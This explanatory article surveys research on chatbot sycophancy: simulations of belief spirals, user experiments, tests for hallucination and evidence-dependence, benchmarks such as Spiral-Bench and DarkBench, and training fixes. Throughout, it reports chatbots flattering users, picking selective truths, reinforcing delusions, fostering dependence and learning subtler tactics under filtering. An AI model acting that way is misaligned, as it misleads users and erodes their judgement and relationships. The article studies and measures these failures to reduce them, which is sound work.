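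The researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random instead of in the user's favour. It caused spirals too, but fewer at every level of π above zero, because random reports don't create the feedback that sycophancy does. A user who has begun to worry about vaccines voices that worry more often, so a sycophantic chatbot gives her more reasons to worry.

The user is "ideal" only in that she applies Bayes' rule perfectly; her assumptions about the chatbot are wrong. It is also hard to say which value of π is realistic. The paper cites *SycEval*, a 2025 study, for an estimate of 50% to 70%. But Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, explains that this study also counted cases where the chatbot gave way to a user who was correct. According to Batista and Griffiths, chatbots changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of the cases.

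### Why true statements and warnings are not enough

In the simulations, spirals were less common when the chatbot couldn't invent anything, but they still increased with π because it could choose which truth to report. When vaccines are safe, each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of pointing to danger, so a chatbot that picks at random reports danger 40% of the time. The chance that at least one of the two pieces in a round points to danger is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If the user has just voiced a fear, a fully sycophantic chatbot reports such a piece whenever it has one. She therefore hears accurate evidence of danger in 64% of these rounds, but treats it as if it had been picked at random.

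Another remedy is to warn the user. In the simulations, the warned user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and exactly how a sycophantic reply works. She estimates how often it is sycophantic (π) from its replies while working out whether vaccines are safe. The warning made spirals much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. They became less common from about 0.6 upwards, because an extreme flatterer is easy to recognise and the user stops learning from it. A moderate flatterer is honest often enough to be worth listening to, but she can't tell which of its replies are honest.

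Combining the remedies did not eliminate the effect either. At π = 0.2 and above, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot still caused more spirals among warned users than an impartial one. It also misled them more often than a chatbot that invented evidence. The researchers suspect that selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

These remaining effects are mathematically guaranteed to be small, though. Someone who reasons perfectly and understands how the chatbot works can become 99% sure of something false in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. The large effects therefore depend on users who trust the chatbot too much. According to the paper, however, even a small rate affects many people when a product has a billion users.

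Real people may also fail to act on their suspicions. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, but their delusions continued to worsen.

### Is sycophantic advice worse than none?

The simulations compare a sycophantic chatbot with an impartial one. Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot at all needs to know how its advice compares with getting no advice, and the evidence on that is more reassuring.

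In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, each person worked through ten of 30 decision problems, such as how much money to share with a stranger. They first indicated which way they were leaning. Then they talked to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one for up to four minutes, or went straight to the decision. If chatbots entrench people's views, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

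The ordinary chatbot brought people 0.22 standard deviations closer together, about a fifth of the gap between people who had no chat. On problems with a correct answer, it also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that people would move apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, most of the convergence disappeared, but people didn't end up significantly further apart than those who had no chat.

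Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn something even from slanted advice, and allow for the slant they are used to. People who used AI at least weekly did converge more than those who used it less. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, but it also raised many points against the user's leaning. In the number puzzle, by contrast, people had little information besides the examples.

So a sycophantic chatbot can be better than no adviser but worse than an impartial one. However, these decisions were mostly unfamiliar and involved small sums, and people may be less willing to hear the other side of a family quarrel.

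### Why people come back

Chatbots that agree with people tend to get better ratings. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots, mostly about political issues. Some chatbots were instructed to validate the user's views and others to challenge them. People consistently preferred the validating chatbots and chose to interact with them.

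The first experiment was about gun control and used GPT-4o. A control group talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs instead (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Iyer reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, so these small shifts may not apply to an ordinary chatbot.

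The third experiment separated facts from validation. When the chatbots supplied facts, an agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme than a disagreeing one did. Without facts, there was no such difference. This fits the sampling account well, because one-sided evidence changed people's minds more than flattery did. Enjoyment depended mainly on validation, so what people enjoyed was largely separate from what influenced them.

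The effects were larger when people discussed personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People with the endorsing chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more, rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions.

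Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma where readers of an online forum had judged the person in their position to be wrong. A single endorsing reply had an even stronger effect on their sense of being right. Whether the reply's tone was warm or machine-like made no difference. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of people who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

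The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people more apologetic rather than endorsement making them less so. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a test on 1,099 people that included a neutral chatbot. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

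In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, extra sycophancy didn't make a chatbot more popular, probably because the ordinary chatbot it was compared with already agreed with people a good deal.

### Do repeated conversations change this?

Most of these studies involved a single short conversation and measured whether people said they would return, not whether they did. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports the longest exception, a three-week experiment that assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day.

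People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one, and the difference grew over the three weeks. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so better knowledge of the user can't explain the growing difference. Participants were still more inclined to ask friends and family than a chatbot for advice, but the sycophantic chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Its users were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. Both effects are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations.

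These participants had agreed to a schedule of conversations, so the study can't show whether sycophancy would have brought them back on their own. Approval also doesn't necessarily make conversations longer. In the experiment by Naveed and Fain, people gave lower ratings to the chatbot told to put accuracy first than to the ordinary one (0.64 points lower for satisfaction, on a five-point scale), but exchanged about as many messages with it. A company that trained on ratings would therefore have favoured the less accurate chatbot, even though conversation length alone would have shown little difference between the two. The accurate chatbot's instructions may also have made it sound colder, so the ratings may partly reflect its tone.

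### Do users notice?

Many people know that chatbots flatter users, but they often fail to recognise it in their own conversations. Stanford (2026) reports that participants in the conflict experiments were as likely to call the sycophantic chatbots objective as the non-sycophantic ones. Some called a chatbot "fair" or "honest" when it had only echoed their views. Rathje and colleagues found a stronger effect, with people considering the validating chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. This mistake is natural because a reply that agrees with you looks the same whether it is based on the evidence or on your opinion.

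In one experiment, distrust of AI offered little protection. Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply about a conflict came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Those who were told it came from AI trusted the source less and rated the reply lower, but the reply influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know that models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

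Some users detect sycophancy by testing the chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examined discussions from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users had put the same question to several chatbots, reworded a question to see whether the answer reversed, or pretended to be somebody else. One had deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. People who post about sycophancy are more likely than most to have noticed it, so the study can't show how common such checks are.

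Those who notice don't always object. Some users who were isolated or dealing with trauma went looking for a chatbot that would affirm them.

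## How can one test whether an answer rests on evidence?

Some suspicious users reword or repeat a question to see whether the chatbot gives the same answer. Researchers have used both methods to measure consistency. Repeating a question is an easy test because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer, but it can't detect a false answer that the chatbot gives every time. To detect that, a tester has to compare the answers with the facts, or change the facts given to the chatbot and see whether its answers change too.

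### Asking the same question many times

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this variation to look for invented facts. If the training text mentioned a person often, repeated answers about that person should agree. "Lionel Messi is a" will probably continue with "footballer", whereas "John Smith is a" could continue with almost any occupation.

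"SelfCheckGPT" describes an experiment in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people, and then wrote each passage another 20 times. In one version of the method, a language model judges whether each of the 20 new passages supports a given sentence from the original. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. A sentence supported by only 5 of the 20 passages scores 0.75 and is probably invented.

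Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured disagreement in meaning. A model answers a question ten times, and a second model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together. In the simpler of two versions, the semantic entropy is

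SE = −Σ p(c) · log p(c), summed over the groups c

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose someone asks ten times which network a phone supports, and the phone has only 4G.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Five "5G", five "4G only" | 0.69 |
| One "5G", nine "4G only" | 0.33 |
| Ten "4G only" | 0 |
| Ten "5G" | 0 |

An even split gives −(0.5 · log 0.5 + 0.5 · log 0.5), or 0.69. The last two rows both get a perfect score, although the answers are right in one row and wrong in the other.

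Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on older open models with questions on subjects such as trivia, biology and arithmetic. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, against 0.69 for an entropy that also counted differences in wording. A chatbot could therefore use semantic entropy to decide when to decline to answer.

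The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model answered the same question sometimes with "1998" and sometimes with "1 October 1998", the method put the two answers in different groups and reported uncertainty, although both were right. Farquhar and colleagues also state that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception.

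### Errors that repeat

Training on approval can produce errors that a consistency test misses. In the earlier invented example of a shop whose raters prefer "yes" to "no" for every phone, the chatbot wrongly says "yes" about 10% of the time for 4G phones before training. If each phone's answers split in that proportion, the entropy is 0.33. Moderate training (β = 4) raises the rate of false "yes" answers to 45% and the entropy to 0.69, so the test would flag the answers. With much stronger training (β = 12), the chatbot wrongly says "yes" 98% of the time, but the entropy falls to 0.11, so by this measure it looks more reliable than it did before training.

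Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well detectors catch errors that a model repeats. They counted an error as repeated if the model's main answer and 15 further attempts all had the same false meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between attempts, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated errors, which is about chance (0.5) or worse. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than small models, but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. Repeated errors may therefore make up a growing share of all errors as models improve.

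More recent models have the same problem. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested GPT-5.4 and three other models on seven sets of questions. All the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that models got wrong, depending on the set. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC of standard semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62.

Those results may be too pessimistic, because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity instead of checking whether each implied the other. Two financial summaries that differ in one figure can score as almost identical. In the set where 99% of the errors fell into one group, a method that used the similarity scores without grouping had an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-5.4, against 0.49 for standard semantic entropy. So the grouping probably hid differences between some of those answers.

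Pawar and colleagues also looked at the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. These helped detect errors in many cases where all the answers agreed. But depending on the question set, 21% to 56% of these unanimous errors showed less uncertainty than a typical correct answer.

Another test is to vary the prompt and see whether the answer changes. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions, for example by shuffling the options. On the medical question set Med-HALT, some models changed their answers to more than half the questions, though their overall accuracy hardly moved. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the models' errors were mostly stable. Ganesh and colleagues concluded that existing hallucination detectors "detect consistency, not correctness", and that stable errors need outside fact-checking or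 better training data.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reword questions to sort a model's confident errors into two types. If any version of the question gets the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, because the model evidently had access to the fact. If every version fails and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, an error that changes from one attempt to the next. About ten rewordings are enough for fairly stable labels. The test may overestimate what a model knows, because a lucky guess on any one rewording counts as access to the fact.

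Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detectors flagged replies like "I'm not sure, but maybe" more often than confident errors. Such detectors mostly warn users about doubts that the replies already express.

Asking a second model is more promising, because models often repeat different errors. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. A detector that also used the second model's internal activity was better at detecting repeated errors in every combination they tested. But this still doesn't check the answer against the world, and two models might agree because raters with the same blind spots trained them both.

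### Checking claims one by one

A long reply usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict is not very informative. Claim-level checking splits the reply into short factual claims and checks whether a source supports each one. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues published FActScore, which does this for biographies using Wikipedia as the source. They found support for 58% of the claims in biographies written by ChatGPT.

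Companies can apply the same procedure to work documents. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, the testing firm's version of a legal test called Harvey LAB checks each piece of work against the documents supplied for the task. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule is sensible for a legal memo, because one invented precedent can ruin the whole memo.

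Claim-level checking misses problems that matter for engagement optimisation. A vague phrase like "ready for modern connectivity" contains hardly any claim to check. A reply that praises a phone's battery but omits its slow network can get a perfect score. The method also can't distinguish a claim based on evidence from one that is correct by chance, because it measures only accuracy against a source.

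Such a test also needs a reliable checker, which is now usually another language model. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of these AI judges on pairs of conversations about machine learning, biomedicine and finance. In each pair, software had planted a single flaw in one turn of one conversation. The flaw might be a contradiction, an evasive reply or a confident answer to a question that the source document left open. A judge got credit only if it picked the better conversation, found the flawed turn and named the type of flaw.

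The judges differed greatly. Weaker ones tended to report the same type of flaw repeatedly, and rewriting the instructions for one mid-ranked judge didn't close the gap. Tang and colleagues used one language model to write the conversations and another to verify them, partly by checking each claim against the source, but a human audit found unreliable labels on some of the hardest pairs. Anyone who reports a score from an AI judge should therefore also report how often people agree with that judge on the same kind of material.

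### Questions with false premises

People readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues use this classic puzzle to illustrate a semantic illusion. A tester can ask a chatbot similar questions and count how often it corrects the false premise.

Questions with false premises can test this because a reply that fits the question smoothly will conflict with the facts. If someone asks why their phone's 5G is so slow and the phone has only 4G, advice about coverage and settings would fit the question, but a correct reply has to say that the phone doesn't support 5G. A tester can go further by inventing a medical syndrome and asking a chatbot for its usual treatment. Any treatment it confidently recommends is then unfounded, because there are no facts about the syndrome.

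The test needs matching questions with true premises, or a chatbot that objects to everything would get the best score. The test alone also can't show why a chatbot failed. The chatbot may accept a false premise to please the user, because it doesn't know the fact, or because its training text contains few answers that dispute the question. Asking about the fact separately can rule out ignorance, for example if the chatbot correctly lists the phone as 4G.

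### Changing the facts

The most direct way to test whether an answer rests on evidence is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. A tester gives the chatbot a document, asks a question, edits the relevant line and asks again in a new conversation. *Machine Bullshit* uses much the same method with its product lists.

A tester can vary the user's wishes at the same time. Suppose a shop runs each of four conversations 100 times and counts how often the chatbot says that a phone supports 5G. The results below are invented.

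| | Sheet lists 5G | Sheet lists 4G only | Effect of the sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| User has no preference | 95% | 15% | 80 points |
| User hopes for 5G | 98% | 60% | 38 points |

The user's hope raises false claims by 45 points and cuts the effect of the sheet by more than half. The chatbot can evidently read the sheet, and most of its false claims come from sycophancy. If both rows had shown an effect of 38 points, the user's hope would not have been the problem, and the shop would have needed to look at how the chatbot handles documents in general.

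The tester should add a sheet with no entry for networks, since a chatbot is more likely to invent an answer when information is missing. Made-up products also help, because a model may have learned about real ones in training. If a document claims that Lyon is the capital of France, a chatbot that still answers Paris has good reason to ignore the document, because the claim is false.

This test works for documents and tool results, which a tester can edit, but not for the billions of words in a model's training text. The tester also has to know which line matters. For a question such as whether to leave a job, dozens of details may be relevant, and people may disagree about how much each should change the advice. Farquhar and colleagues suggested combining semantic entropy with rewordings and counterfactual scenarios, as a form of cross-examination. That would partly fix the method, because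 a chatbot that gives the same answer ten times before an edit and ten times after it would no longer pass.

### How often do leading models guess?

When a model has no document to consult, a tester can at least check whether it abstains on questions it can't answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs it, calls its main measure of guessing the "hallucination rate":

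rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

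| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

The 59% does not mean that most of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are false. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets more of the questions right than Astra does. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 12 incorrectly, and declines 8. It gave a wrong answer to 12 of the 20 questions it didn't get right, so its rate is 60%. Another model answers 20 correctly and 8 incorrectly, and declines 72, so its rate is 8/80, or 10%. But 13% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 29% of the second's, so a user who never checks answers would be safer with the first model despite its worse rate.

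Real models show the same pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, about 12% of its answers were wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. The rate helps show whether a model declines to answer rather than answering wrongly, but it needs to be read together with accuracy.

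The firm's overall ranking of models does reward abstention. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the ranking and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%. The chatbot in the earlier example knows 60 answers out of 100 and could guess each of the other 40 with a one-in-four chance of being right. If the score for avoiding hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the chatbot earns 11 points by abstaining and 7 by guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked for this kind of change to benchmarks.

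We can't tell from these rates whether a company optimised its chatbot for engagement. The models differ in size, training text, fine-tuning and rewards, and the questions involve no user who hopes for a particular answer. The rate also depends on settings unrelated to training. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort. A company can also change the rate greatly from one model to the next. OpenAI's fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). That comparison used an older set of questions, so GPT-6.2 Astra, at 59%, is not necessarily worse than GPT-6 Astra.

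### Asking from both sides

A tester can measure a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user by describing the same dispute from two points of view. The facts stay the same, but in some conversations the user is a tenant who wants a deposit back, and in others the user is the landlord who kept it. If the chatbot favours the tenant in 85% of the tenant's conversations and 30% of the landlord's, the 55-point gap comes from which party is asking.

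This test works even when nobody knows who is legally right, because conflicting verdicts can't both be right. But the two accounts must contain the same facts, and real people on opposite sides of a quarrel seldom give the same ones. A gap of zero doesn't prove good judgement, because a chatbot that always sides with tenants would have no gap. The tester should therefore also change a fact that matters, such as whether the landlord has photographs of the damage, and check that the verdict changes.

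### Objecting to correct answers

Another common test uses questions the chatbot answers correctly. The tester objects to each answer and counts how often the chatbot abandons it. OpenAI's required checks did not include such a test before the April 2025 update.

If a tester objects only to correct answers and counts how often the chatbot abandons them, a chatbot that never changes its answer gets the best score. The tester should therefore also object to wrong answers and count how often the chatbot abandons those. The difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

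| Invented chatbot | Gives up right answers | Gives up wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| Compliant | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Responsive | 10% | 60% | 50 points |

A chatbot whose answers rest on evidence should change them much more often when a user quotes the product sheet, which provides a lot of evidence, than when a user asks "Are you sure?", which provides almost none.

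Scores from different tests are hard to compare, as the conflicting results for OLMo 3 showed. A low score on a standard test is also weak evidence that a chatbot doesn't mislead people, because it may mislead only a few susceptible users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. A tester has to imitate those users to find the problem.

### Long simulated conversations

A chatbot may build on its own mistakes over a long conversation, which a test with one or two messages can't detect. Spiral-Bench, which the developer Sam Paech released in August 2025, therefore runs 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. A language model plays a trusting, suggestible user who drifts towards strange ideas. Another model reads the transcripts and counts protective behaviour, such as disagreeing or calming the user down, and risky behaviour, such as flattery, reinforcing delusions or claiming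 to be conscious. These counts produce a safety score from 0 to 100. In the first results, GPT-5 scored 87 and a version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 22. Both models are now old, but the gap shows how much chatbots can differ with the same kind of user.

In Spiral-Bench, the chatbot writes its replies during the conversation, so its early claims can become premises for later ones. This makes the test more realistic than one with a prepared conversation. But its 20-turn conversations are short compared with the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the longest of which had more than 5,000 messages. The simulated user also can't consult friends, get bored or return the next day because they enjoyed the conversation.

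The judge is a weak point too, because it may flag too many messages, as Gemini did in those chat logs. It may also count a pleasant tone as reinforcement, or miss a delusion that the chatbot expresses in sober language.

A safety score of this kind measures how a chatbot behaves towards a troubled user, not whether its statements depend on facts. Testers could also check this by introducing evidence partway through a conversation. In the one about the carpenter from Belfast, the simulated user could paste in the shipyard's employment list at turn 30, with Thomas on the list in only half of the runs. If the chatbot's biography put him on the Titanic either way, the story would no longer depend on the evidence.

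### Tests of engagement-seeking

Some tests directly check whether a chatbot tries to keep the user engaged. The best known is DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025. It is named after dark patterns, which are design tricks that get people to do things they didn't intend, such as signing up for a subscription. The test has 660 prompts in six categories, including sycophancy and "user retention", which means trying to create a sense of friendship that a chatbot can't really offer. Three AI models judged whether each reply contained the pattern being tested.

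Across 14 chatbots, the judges found dark patterns in 48% of replies. One version of Meta's Llama 3 showed the retention pattern in 97% of the relevant replies. Sycophancy was the rarest category overall, at 13%. A chatbot can evidently encourage attachment without agreeing with everything the user says, so testing for one is a poor substitute for testing for the other.

These figures come from models that companies have long since replaced. The figures also overstate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the prompts to bring it out. The judges came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose chatbots were among those tested, and the judges may be too lenient towards habits they share with those chatbots.

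A high retention score on DarkBench doesn't prove that a company trained its model for engagement. A model can pick up a friendly manner from novels or from the examples used in fine-tuning. A company could also raise engagement with replies that no judge would call manipulative, such as longer explanations with more citations. DarkBench can identify a suspicious style, but it doesn't show how that style relates to users' behaviour or to the accuracy of the answers.

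### Accuracy and engagement in the same A/B test

Companies already run A/B tests to measure engagement, so they would only need to fact-check replies in the same experiments to see how engagement and accuracy are related. Suppose a company wants to know whether a stronger reward for thumbs-ups makes its chatbot less accurate. It could train three versions that differ only in the weight on that reward, and randomly assign users to them. It would then compare each version's user signals and return visits with the share of false claims in a random sample of its replies. The people or models checking the claims shouldn't be told which version produced them.

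Whole conversations are hard to compare because a more engaging chatbot may attract longer chats about personal matters, which contain different claims from short chats about phones. To avoid this, the company could check only the reply to each user's first message after the experiment begins, since random assignment makes those messages similar on average across versions. It could also give all three versions the same product sheets, edit the facts in them, and check whether the answers change to match.

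The sample has to be large enough to detect small differences. If 4% of replies contain a false claim in one version and 5% in another, then by a standard rule of thumb, the company needs to check about 7,000 replies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Human checking on that scale is expensive, but the sample is a tiny fraction of a large product's traffic. The company should also sample heavy users separately, because harm to a small group would hardly change the average.

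If engagement and false claims both rose with the weight on the engagement reward, that would be strong evidence that the reward causes the errors. If engagement rose and accuracy stayed the same, critics would need evidence of some other harm. An A/B test between two ordinary releases could show whether the new one was less accurate, but not whether the reward was the cause, because too much else changes between releases.

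Outsiders can't run this experiment on a commercial chatbot. They can buy access to a model and ask it thousands of questions, but they can't vary its rewards, assign users to different versions or see which users return. OpenAI measured engagement this way before its April 2025 release, but it has not published accuracy figures from the same test.

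## Which changes to training reduce the problem?

If a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, developers can change what its training rewards. Other remedies can leave the bad incentive in place. When Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations, for example, their chatbot learned subtler tactics. Most of the proposals below come from 2025 and 2026, and researchers have tested nearly all of them on small open models.

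### Penalising agreement

The most direct change is to deduct points when a reply endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues worked out how large the deduction should be. Their corrected reward is

r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y), where λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀))

As before, r is the reward model's score, β is how hard training pushes for reward, and A is 1 if the reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of e^(β · r) is m₁ for agreeing replies and m₀ for corrections.

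In the earlier example, agreeing replies scored 0.5 higher than corrections, β was 4, and training raised agreement with a false belief from 30% to 76%. In that case m₁/m₀ is e², so the penalty λ is 2/4, or 0.5. This exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing replies, so agreement stays at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other way of preventing the increase changes the result of RLHF less. But the penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that was sycophantic before RLHF stays sycophantic.

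They did not test the penalty. The penalty requires software that can recognise agreement, which is hard to do when a reply endorses a belief only by what it leaves out. A chatbot may also learn to agree in ways that the software does not detect.

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise sycophantic replies. They subtracted its score from the reward and used the result to choose among several drafts. The chosen replies were less sycophantic. However, choosing among drafts gives a chatbot much less opportunity to exploit the probe's mistakes than training does.

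In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) worked with the kind of data that had made OLMo 3 sycophantic, although almost none of the examples looked sycophantic. Filtering such data didn't solve the problem. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and, during training, penalised the model for relying on that pattern to prefer one reply over another. The model could still recognise that a reply agreed with the user, but training discouraged it from preferring the reply for that reason. This reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and preserved their general abilities.

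### When the user is right

An agreement penalty should apply only when the user is wrong. Suppose a user is right, the chatbot agrees 90% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement and disagreement equally. If the software mistakenly applies the penalty of 0.5 in this case, training with a β of 4 cuts agreement to 55%.

Balanced training data can help. In an experiment from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), each trivia question appeared once with a user suggesting a wrong answer and once with a user suggesting the right one. The preferred reply corrected the first user and agreed with the second, so a model couldn't do well by always disagreeing.

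*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training against sycophancy also makes models reject valid corrections. Its method, SMART, searches for lines of reasoning that resist the user's opinion and trains the model on them. For 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly, a user suggested the correct answer and added "I am not sure". Models trained with SMART accepted the correction 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. Some of the refusals may be reasonable, since an unsure user's guess is weak evidence.

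*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested how models respond when the user offers real evidence. Several existing methods for reducing sycophancy made models less likely to give in to pressure, but often also less likely to change their answers for a good reason. The trade-off often remained even when the researchers optimised for both goals. Giving in to pressure and responding to evidence seem to rely on some of the same parts of the model, which would explain why it is hard to reduce one without the other.

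In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) designed a reward that distinguished following the evidence from giving in to the user. For each of 800 questions, they prepared two documents that supported opposite answers. The user insisted on the same answer whichever document was supplied, with varying claims to authority. A reply earned points for matching what the model would have written about the same document without the pressure, and lost points for hedging or echoing the user. The document supported the user half the time, so always disagreeing would have been a poor strategy.

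For Mistral-7B, the amount by which pressure shifted factual answers fell from 0.049 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference between its answers to opposite documents rose from 0.29 to 0.38. Some improvement was expected, because the reward and these measures used the same software to compare texts. The tests by Sharma's team are better evidence, because Mohsin and colleagues had not used them in training. In those tests, sycophancy fell by up to 17 percentage points when users suggested a wrong answer. An early version of the training produced short, evasive replies, so the researchers first fine-tuned the models on answers written without pressure and limited how far the models could drift from those answers.

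### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Developers often don't know which answer is correct. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses a reward that doesn't require them to know. The reward comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method for surveys that Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than the respondents predicted.

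Here the respondents are 64 replies by one model to the same message, in which a user gives an opinion on a true-or-false question. Each reply contains an answer and a predicted percentage. Its reward is

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σ x̄ⱼ · log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ), summed over the possible answers j

where k is the reply's own answer, x̄ is the share of replies that gave an answer, y is the share that this reply predicted, and ȳ is the geometric mean of all the predictions. The first term, the information score, rewards surprisingly common answers. The second rewards accurate predictions and is zero for a perfect one.

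Suppose a user insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and every reply includes a prediction that 70% of the group will agree.

| Answer | Share of replies | Predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" (the user's view) | 60% | 70% | −0.15 |
| "False" | 40% | 30% | +0.29 |

All the replies get the same prediction score (−0.02), so the ones that answer "false" get a higher reward, and training makes that answer more likely. A reward for matching the majority would have favoured the user's view.

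Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group of replies, one that only repeats the user's view scores lower on average than an honest one. This is because if a model's own knowledge leads it to an answer in one reply, that knowledge has probably led it to the same answer in more of the other replies than it predicted. Copying the user's view provides no such information about the other replies.

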